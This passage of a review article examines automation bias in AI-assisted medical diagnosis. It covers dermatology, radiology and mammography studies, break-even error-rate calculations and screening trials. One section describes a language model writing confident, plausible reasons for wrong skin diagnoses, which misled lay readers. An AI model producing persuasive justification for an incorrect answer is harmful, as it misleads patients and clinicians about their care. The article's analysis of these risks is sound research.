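| Heatmap | The regions that most influenced the AI | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | Other images with the diagnosis the AI had chosen | +10.9 | −17.0 |
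| Written explanation | A language model's reasons for the diagnosis | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation increased the gain from correct advice by slightly more than half and the loss from wrong advice by slightly less than half. One would expect this if the explanation made people more likely to follow the advice without helping them judge it. The additional loss was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but its size is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between participants, it was 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

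People still did better overall with the written explanation, because the AI was usually right. Their accuracy rose by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 with the prediction alone. Based on the figures in the table, the written explanation would be the better display unless the AI was wrong about more than roughly 42% of images.

The way the team produced the explanations helps account for the result. One model made the diagnosis, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for it, even when the diagnosis was wrong. In one case, the AI had mistaken an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a lay person had little reason to object. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations seldom invented features but often relied on ambiguous ones.

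The similar images were one-sided too, since they always showed the diagnosis that the AI had chosen. Readers therefore couldn't compare the closest examples of moles with the closest examples of melanomas.

Lay people also had trouble telling good explanations from bad. Three dermatologists rated the quality of each explanation. When the AI was right, written explanations they rated as poor were still more persuasive than heatmaps they rated as poor. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone. A more tentative explanation might mislead fewer people, but the researchers did not test one.

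### Whether the physicians really resisted

The same team gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: typing up to three diagnoses for each skin image. Without AI, the physicians' leading diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of images, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any of the four displays. Zewe concludes in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that wrong advice did not mislead clinicians.

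The experiment can't establish that, because the physicians made very few correct diagnoses that the AI's mistakes could have changed. About half of them answered before seeing the AI's suggestions, and each of these physicians saw two or three images that the AI got wrong, for a total of roughly 190 readings. If they were right about 11.5% of these images, they made only about 22 correct diagnoses, divided among four displays. They may also have replaced their own wrong diagnoses with the AI's wrong ones, as some of Groh's doctors did, but this wouldn't have changed their accuracy.

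Xu and colleagues also report that the people who deferred most to the AI were the least accurate without it. They call participants "deferential" if all their correct final answers were on images that the AI got right. Among lay people, deferential participants had an initial accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the other participants.

This definition of deference also includes people who ignore the AI and read badly. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time has about a 78% chance of getting both of two given images wrong without any advice. Some of the link between deference and low skill is therefore built into the definition. The same problem affects the comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians and were more often classed as deferential.

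Written explanations seemed to help the physicians least, raising accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), so the data don't show that explanations made the advice less useful. Physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had written explanations (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). Better-judged confidence could help a physician decide when to refer a patient to a dermatologist, even if the diagnosis itself is no better.

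### Persuasive reasons and expert readers

Well-argued reasons can mislead radiologists too. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment by Jiyoung Song's team at Seoul National University Hospital, in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with help from large language models. In one arrangement, GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions and was right 76% of the time. In the other, GPT-4o worked from the images and was right 27% of the time.

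When the model gave better reasons, readers were less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (1.71). They were less likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had more expertise (0.54) or more confidence in their own reading (0.80). For example, if readers would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise that to 42%, and one of 0.54 would lower it to 19%. AuntMinnie, which reported the odds ratios, doesn't say how large a difference in quality or expertise each one refers to.

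One patient had a rare tumour of the lining of the lung, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma, a different rare tumour. Its reasons scored four out of five for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the suggestion.

The example also shows why the odds ratio for quality is hard to interpret. A model can write better reasons for a plausible wrong diagnosis than for an implausible one, but readers would be more likely to accept the plausible diagnosis even without the reasons. Song's team did not randomly assign good and bad reasons to the same diagnosis, so it can't fully separate the effects of the reasons and the diagnosis. Xu's experiment with lay people is stronger on this point because it assigned the displays at random.

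*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, which included errors the model had made itself. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and CT or MRI images. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

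The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians catch the model's mistakes. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. The ranges come from separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations.

| Output | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% to 94% | 30% |
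| List of five possible diagnoses | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They did better mainly because they agreed with more of the right diagnoses, and because the model was right about 16 of the 20 patients when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it did not. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that reasoning helped these radiologists, who had 13.6 years of medical experience on average, reject errors, or that it made errors much more persuasive to them.

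The list of five diagnoses looks much worse, although doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options feels complete and discourages readers from thinking of others.

However, the model misdiagnosed different patients with each kind of output, so the wrong diagnoses on the lists may have been harder to reject. When the team compared only the patients on whom all three outputs were equally correct or incorrect, radiologists with the list were right 95.8% of the time and those with the reasoning 94.0%. These percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight patients, but they suggest that differences in which patients the model misdiagnosed could explain much of the poor result with the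 list.

### Why heatmaps seemed to work in only one experiment

The radiologists in Pesapane's study followed about half as many altered recommendations when they had heatmaps, by far the largest benefit in any of these experiments. But heatmaps hardly helped the clinicians in Jabbour's 2023 survey, and that result deserves more weight because her team assigned the heatmaps at random.

Xu's experiment with lay people, which also assigned heatmaps at random, had a similar result. Adding heatmaps to the prediction changed both the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice by less than one percentage point.

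The radiologists in Pesapane's study may also have noticed that the heatmaps didn't match the altered recommendations, a clue they would seldom get when a real system makes an error. Nobody has yet tested radiologists with randomly assigned heatmaps from a model that learned the wrong feature.

### What a confidence score can add

A confidence score can help readers catch errors if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. In Maron's experiment the score was much lower for wrong diagnoses, but the dermatologists still accepted many of them.

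Prinster's experiment can't show whether readers use confidence to detect errors, because the team chose each score at random between 65% and 94%. When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes than with comparison images only if the AI's confidence was low, and the other physicians did so only if it was high. Prinster's team suggests that high confidence particularly swayed the non-radiologists. If so, wrong advice shown with high confidence would be especially dangerous for them, but these results cover only correct advice.

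Song's team found that the model's confidence was strongly associated with readers using its advice well (odds ratio 3.82), though less so among experts. This fits the idea that confidence is useful when it reflects accuracy, but it doesn't show that the model's confidence caused readers to use the advice well.

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system for mammograms that Manisha Bahl and her colleagues presented at the RSNA conference in December 2026. The system labels each AI result as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain, and readers are supposed to use their own judgement for the uncertain ones. Readers' average sensitivity was 95% with this system (the article also gives 93%), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% unaided. Specificity did not differ significantly. Hall doesn't report how often readers followed wrong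 advice, so these results don't show whether the labels reduced automation bias.

In Jabbour's 2025 experiment, clinicians seemed to take a message that the AI was deferring to them as a sign that the disease was absent. Radiologists might read the "uncertain" label the same way, or as a hint that something is there, which is a reason for caution about using it.

### Reading the image before seeing the advice

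Pesapane's and Xu's teams both favour having doctors form their own opinion before they see the AI's. The idea is reasonable, but neither experiment shows that it reduces errors.

In Pesapane's experiment, the rates for wrong advice were nearly equal whether the advice was shown first or second. Both are shares of 180 readings, but only the rate for advice shown first includes wrong answers that the radiologists would have given anyway. A fair comparison would use the share of final answers that matched the wrong advice in each order, but the published counts don't include that share for advice shown second.

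Xu and colleagues randomly assigned half of their participants to answer first with the AI's advice visible and then with it hidden. The others answered unaided and then with the advice. Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders, differing by 0.5 percentage points among lay people (p = 0.65) and two points among physicians (p = 0.57).

The abstract nevertheless states that showing the advice first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. The main text bases this on the share of "deferential" participants. Among lay people, that share was 8.4 percentage points higher with the advice first, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians with written explanations, it was 19 points higher. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight groups, so 19 points is only about four people, and the "deferential" label is not very informative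 about physicians anyway.

Committing to an answer clearly doesn't prevent readers from abandoning it, as Maron's dermatologists and Micocci's GPs often did when the advice was wrong.

Reading the image before seeing the software's marks may be more useful against missed disease. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite a study of lung nodules on CT in which readers who had the software's marks from the start read faster but found fewer nodules than readers without the software. If readers search less carefully because they have seen no marks, looking at the image alone first should prevent this. It would not help readers who notice a tumour and then dismiss it because the software left it unmarked. Neither Pesapane's group nor Xu's tested reading order on lesions that real software had missed.

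A full unaided reading also takes time, and advice that arrives after it may help less. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. A reader who holds firmly to a first answer will resist correct advice as well as wrong advice.

### Which remedies have the best support

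Hiding doubtful AI advice gave clinicians the clearest benefit. In Jabbour's 2025 experiment, it brought unnecessary treatment back to about the level seen without AI, but did not reduce the withholding of necessary treatment. Hiding an error means clinicians don't have to recognize it, but the method depends on software that can predict its own mistakes. It will fail on errors made with high confidence, which are probably the hardest for readers to resist.

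A hospital has good reason to ask for an unaided reading first if it has the time. This would give it the record of first impressions that Pesapane's team recommends, although these experiments don't show that reading first protects readers from wrong advice. If the software displays confidence scores, the hospital should also check that the scores are lower when the software is wrong.

Explanations can help readers find an abnormality that the AI has correctly identified, as boxes did with the rib fracture. But none of these randomized comparisons of explained and unexplained advice shows that explanations make clinicians reject wrong advice more often, so hospitals shouldn't rely on them as a safeguard.

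Written explanations are a risk for lay people. They misled Xu's volunteers more than any other format, and they are what people get when they send a chatbot a photograph of a mole. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) cites a poll in which one in three people used AI chatbots for health advice. Most of them will not have made a diagnosis of their own first to compare with the answer.

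## How large the harms are against the gains

Software that badly misleads readers when it is wrong can still make them more accurate overall if it is wrong rarely enough. Anyone can calculate how rare its errors must be using readers' accuracy before and after the advice.

### The break-even error rate

Let G be the rise in accuracy over unaided reading when the advice is right, H the fall when it is wrong, and e the share of readings with wrong advice. Readers then gain G points in a share 1 − e of the readings and lose H points in the rest:

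net change = (1 − e)G − eH

In the earlier example of 100 hypothetical readings, G and H were both 20 points and 40% of the advice was wrong. The net change is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 points, which matches the rise from 70% to 74%.

If e is the AI's error rate, G the average gain from a correct suggestion, and H the average harm from a wrong one, the gains and harms cancel when (1 − e)G = eH. The break-even error rate is therefore G/(G + H), and above it the AI does more harm than good on average.

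In the limb X-ray survey by Rainey and colleagues, G was 13.4 points and H was 4.8, so the break-even rate is 13.4/18.2, or about 74%. The rate is about 58% for students (G = 13.0, H = 9.6) and 77% for qualified radiographers (G = 14.7, H = 4.3). Taken literally, the 77% figure means that qualified radiographers would have benefited even from software that was wrong 75% of the time.

The formula also reproduces the survey's overall results if one number is corrected. Rainey and colleagues write that the AI was right about 12 of the 21 examinations, but their averages are consistent only with 13. With the other eight wrong, the formula gives net gains of 4.4 points for students and 7.5 for radiographers, the same figures they report.

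The break-even rates are much less certain. If every answer counts equally, instead of every examination, they become 64% for students and 82% for radiographers. The baseline matters more, because seeing the whole examination before the final answer probably helped participants whatever the AI advised. If that help was worth six points, the AI itself caused a gain of about 7 points and a loss of about 11, and the break-even rate was only 40%.

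### Why Jabbour's figures give a much lower rate

In the 2023 survey by Jabbour and colleagues, the standard model without heatmaps raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, the gains and losses would cancel out if about 20% of the AI vignettes came with the biased model (2.9/14.2). With heatmaps, the break-even share is 33%. In the survey, the biased model accompanied half of the six AI vignettes, so accuracy without heatmaps fell by an average of 4.2 points across the six.

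Here e is the share of readings made with a biased model. Suppose a model always reports pneumonia in patients over 80 and otherwise behaves like the standard one. By this calculation, it would lower overall accuracy in a hospital where more than a fifth of the patients were over 80. The 20% can't be compared directly with Rainey's 74%, because the standard model also makes mistakes and its 2.9-point gain is already net of losses. The biased models were also built to be wrong about only one of the three diseases, so when they are used for a fifth of readings, about one prediction in 15 is biased.

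The break-even estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.5 to 5.2 points for the gain and 7.2 to 15.5 points for the loss. The least favourable combination of these limits gives a break-even rate of 3%, and the most favourable gives 42%.

Much of the difference between the two surveys probably comes from the participants' unaided accuracy, U. A reader who couldn't tell right advice from wrong would adopt the AI's answer in some fixed share f of disagreements. Right advice can correct only the share 1 − U of cases that the reader got wrong alone, so G = f(1 − U), and wrong advice can do harm only in the share U that the reader got right, so H = fU. The break-even rate is then 1 − U, the reader's own error rate, so advice helps such a reader only if the AI is wrong less often than the reader is.

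Jabbour's clinicians were right 73% of the time unaided, so on this reasoning they would gain only from an adviser that was wrong less than 27% of the time. Rainey's participants were right about 54% of the time and would have gained from almost any adviser that was right more than half the time. Their break-even error rate of 74% is well above the 46% that this rule predicts, so either they recognized some of the errors or the flawed baseline makes their result look better than it was. A six-point improvement from seeing the whole examination would be enough to remove the difference.

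The scores attached to the errors also differed. Jabbour's biased models always gave the disease a high score, whereas Rainey's AI gave one wrong diagnosis a confidence of only 65% and another 99%.

The next table applies the formula to Rainey's survey and to five skin experiments that recorded answers before and after the advice. Tschandl's figures are for the median reader, and Xu's are for lay people who saw only the prediction.

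| | G | H | Break-even rate | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainey and colleagues | 13.4 | 4.8 | 74% | 38% |
| Tschandl | 9.5 | 6.3 | 60% | 22% |
| Maron | 15 | 22 | 41% | 18% |
| Micocci | 14.4 | 24 | 38% | 20% |
| Xu | 8.6 | 14.6 | 37% | 17% |
| Küper | 3.2 | 7.1 | 31% | 21% |

In four of the six experiments, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy more than a right one raised it. The AI still helped on average in all six, because it was wrong less often than the break-even rate.

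### Why a missing baseline rules out the calculation

Dratsch's study can't go in the table because it had no unaided readings. Its inexperienced readers were right on 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. If the two groups of mammograms were equally hard, the difference of 59.9 points is G + H, which gives the denominator of the fraction but not the numerator.

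Because the readers' unaided accuracy is unknown, the break-even rate could be almost anything. If they would have been right 30% of the time unaided, G was about 50 points, H about 10, and the break-even rate 83%. If they would have been right 70% of the time, G was about 10, H about 50, and the rate 16%. Gaube's first survey also lacks this figure.

### A missed cancer and a needless recall

The formula counts every error equally, although some errors harm patients more than others. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* gives the example of an imaging device used on 1,000 skin lesions, 200 of them melanomas. The device would miss 14 melanomas and raise 451 false alarms, so it would classify 53.5% of the lesions correctly. Someone who called every lesion harmless would classify 80% correctly but miss all 200 melanomas.

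The screening study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues shows the same conflict in readers who use AI. Two radiologists read each of 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and discussed every case that either flagged.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled | 307 of 379 (81%) | 284 of 379 (75%) |
| Healthy women recalled | 124 of 379 (33%) | 53 of 379 (14%) |
| Correct decisions | 562 of 758 (74%) | 610 of 758 (80%) |

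The AI raised accuracy by about six points. But the radiologists found 23 fewer cancers and made 71 fewer needless recalls, or about three recalls avoided for each cancer missed. If a missed cancer is worse than three needless recalls, the AI did more harm than good on this set. Fifteen of the 23 cancers were invasive tumours no larger than 15 mm, which screening is meant to catch early.

The balance between needless recalls prevented and cancers missed would be different in real screening, where perhaps six women in 1,000 have cancer. The same fall in sensitivity would mean about 0.4 more missed cancers per 1,000 women. The original screening radiologists had already cleared 98% of the healthy women in this set, so for radiologists performing at that level, an AI could prevent at most about 16 needless recalls per 1,000 women, or roughly 40 for each additional cancer missed. Accuracy figures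 can't settle whether that trade-off is acceptable, because it depends on how people weigh a missed cancer against needless recalls.

The direction of the change depended on the threshold the team set for the software. At the chosen threshold, the AI alone flagged 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women. With the AI, the radiologists' results fell between their unaided results and the AI's, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that AI shifts readers towards its own balance of sensitivity and specificity. A lower threshold might therefore have produced more recalls and fewer missed cancers.

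After seeing the AI's output, the first reader dropped 66 flags and the second dropped 102, but together they added only six. They had rated almost all of the dropped cases 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, so the AI mainly changed their decisions on cases they were already unsure about. Of the 168 dropped flags, 57 were on women who had cancer.

The formula also leaves out reading time. The average reading took 13 seconds with AI and 21 without it, and a screening programme short of radiologists might value the shorter reading time even if accuracy stayed the same.

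### Trust changes with the error rate

G and H depend on how willing readers are to follow the AI, which depends on how often they see it fail. In Rainey's survey, average trust in AI fell from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers after each participant had seen three examinations. In Groh's experiment, doctors adopted identical suggestions more often when they came from the more accurate version of the AI. An experiment with many planted errors may therefore underestimate both the gain and the loss that reliable software would produce.

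If readers become more willing to follow right and wrong advice alike, the break-even rate stays the same, because G and H grow by the same factor, which cancels out of G/(G + H). The effects themselves get larger. Suppose that G is 10 points, H is 20 and the AI is wrong 10% of the time, for a net gain of 7 points. An update then halves the error rate, and readers respond by following the AI a quarter more often, which raises G to 12.5 and H to 25. Each error now does more damage, but the net gain rises to 10.6 points. The total loss from wrong advice also falls, from 2 points to 1.25, because the error rate halves while the harm per error grows by only a quarter.

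The break-even rate changes if readers' judgement changes. Readers can reduce H and keep G by learning where the software fails, but if they stop checking, they may lose the ability to reject errors they would once have noticed.

### Where the software's errors fall

The formula also assumes that the errors in the experiment resemble those in practice. If software tends to fail on cases that readers also find hard, they would get fewer of those cases right unaided, so H is smaller than in an experiment with errors planted on easy images. But the software is then also less useful, because it fails where readers most need help.

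Rainey's participants did better unaided on the examinations that the AI got wrong (62%) than on those it got right (49%), so the AI's errors did not cluster on hard cases. In Maron's experiment, the network's errors did cluster somewhat on hard cases, since the dermatologists' unaided accuracy was 56% on the images it got wrong and 67% on the others.

*AuntMinnie's AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* describes a screening study of 24,543 women, 148 of whom had cancer. The AI's sensitivity was 89.9%, so it missed 15 cancers. Radiologists still found 12 of those 15. The errors clustered, however, because radiologists missed 20% of the cancers that the AI missed and only 4% (five of 133) of those that it found.

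When radiologists are already good, there is little room for AI to increase the net number of cancers found. With these numbers, the AI could add at most five. In Taib's experiment, readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on the cancers that the software had missed, and the same fall on these 15 cancers would mean about five fewer found. This calculation combines different readers and different images, so it is only an illustration, but it suggests that even software that misses one cancer in ten could leave the total number found unchanged.

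False alarms seem to cluster less. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a comparison in which AI and radiologists each raised false alarms on 10% of examinations, but only 13% of the false alarms overlapped, so most of the AI's false alarms were on images that the radiologists had cleared. Such false alarms could overturn far more correct decisions than those in Taib's experiment could.

### Average gains with ordinary errors

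Most reader studies use real software without adding errors, so they measure the net change directly. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) combined ten studies of clinicians diagnosing skin cancer. With AI, pooled sensitivity rose from 74.8% (95% confidence interval 68.6 to 80.1) to 81.1% (74.4 to 86.5), and pooled specificity rose from 81.5% (73.9 to 87.3) to 86.1% (79.2 to 90.9).

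Clinicians with the least dermatology training gained the most, as expected if the readers' own error rate sets the break-even point. Sensitivity rose by 13 points among non-dermatologists, eight among residents and five among dermatologists, and specificity rose in all three groups. But results for non-dermatologists differ between reviews. The umbrella review of skin cancer screening cites a 28-point gain in generalists' sensitivity but a six-point fall in their specificity.

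The ten studies include Maron's experiment and Tschandl's first one, which shows why a good average is weak evidence about H. Maron's dermatologists contributed a clear net gain, even though they gave up 39% of the correct answers that the network contradicted. In nine of the 12 studies that Krakowski and colleagues reviewed, the same readers diagnosed the same cases first without AI and then with it. A second look can improve a diagnosis by itself, so some of the gain may not come from the AI.

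Later syntheses in other fields point the same way:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (23 studies) | From 67% to 79% | From 82% to 87% |
| *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (20 datasets) | +13 points (10 to 17) | +2 points (0 to 3) |

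The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of studies. In the cancer imaging review, half of the studies raised concerns about bias, and the typical study had only five or six readers. In the fracture review, the gains varied greatly between datasets.

Experienced readers may gain little. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a reader study from Singapore, senior residents' sensitivity rose from 55.4% to 64.1% with AI. Consultants' sensitivity rose from 68.5% to 70.5%, an increase chance could easily explain.

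The gains may also shrink outside test sets. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* pooled prospective studies in which AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, against 75.3% for dermatologists. Dermatologists who followed such software indiscriminately would gain nothing, since it was no more accurate than they were. They could still benefit if they recognized which suggestions to trust.

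The best evidence on the net effect in practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. If wrong all-clears had made radiologists miss many more cancers than the AI helped them find, the rate should have risen. But the trial tested a whole way of organizing screening, so it can't show how often radiologists gave up a correct reading.

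### Flags that radiologists did not follow

Readers can also lose accuracy by ignoring correct advice. The largest body of evidence on this comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which two radiologists and a commercial AI independently assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compared these decisions by which of the three had flagged the mammogram.

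| Flagged by | Discussed | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| One radiologist and AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the radiologists recalled the woman about a third as often as when only one radiologist had. Yet they found twice as many cancers in the AI-flagged group. The lower recall rate is the opposite of automation bias, and some of the women in that group who were not recalled may also have had cancer.

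The radiologists had some reason to be more sceptical of the AI's flags. Two of them had already cleared every woman in the AI-only group, whereas only one had cleared the women flagged by a single colleague. *AuntMinnie's Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers acknowledge these mammograms may have contained signs that are less obvious to people, so the low recall rate need not reflect mistrust. The higher share of cancers among the women recalled doesn't prove mistrust either, because the radiologists may have recalled only the clearest of the AI's cases. The researchers have to wait for the interval cancers to know how many cancers the radiologists wrongly dismissed.

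Part of the difference also comes from in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. *Diagnostic Imaging's AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that invasive cancers made up 13% of the AI's flags (about 11 cancers) and 3.07% of a single radiologist's (about eight).

In the third row of the table, radiologists overruled the AI and recalled 360 women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not. Of these women, 351 turned out not to have cancer. Following the AI would have spared them a recall but missed the cancers of the other nine. Because the radiologists read the mammograms independently of the AI, the lack of an AI flag could not affect their first reading the way it may have affected Taib's readers.

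Readers who ignore correct advice can also lose the benefit of good software. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for a bowel blockage on children's X-rays. The AI detected 81.7% of the cases, but the radiologists detected 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it. Their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93.0%, mostly because of one radiologist who had raised many false alarms. Like Al-Bazzaz's readers, they seem to have used the AI more to dismiss suspicions than to form new ones.

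In some experiments, readers lose more correct answers by ignoring right advice than by following wrong advice. When Maron's dermatologists were wrong and the network was right, they kept their own diagnosis 54% of the time, which was about 15 of every 100 images. They gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one in about four of every 100. Agarwal's radiologists also gave the AI too little weight on average. Readers can't know at the time which advice is right, so even an ideal reader would not diagnose all 15 of those images correctly.

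Encouraging readers to trust the AI more would recover some of the gains they miss by rejecting correct suggestions, but it would also make them less accurate on the images that the AI gets wrong. The dermatologists in Maron's study would have been more accurate overall if they had always followed the network, but they would have been wrong about every image it misdiagnosed.
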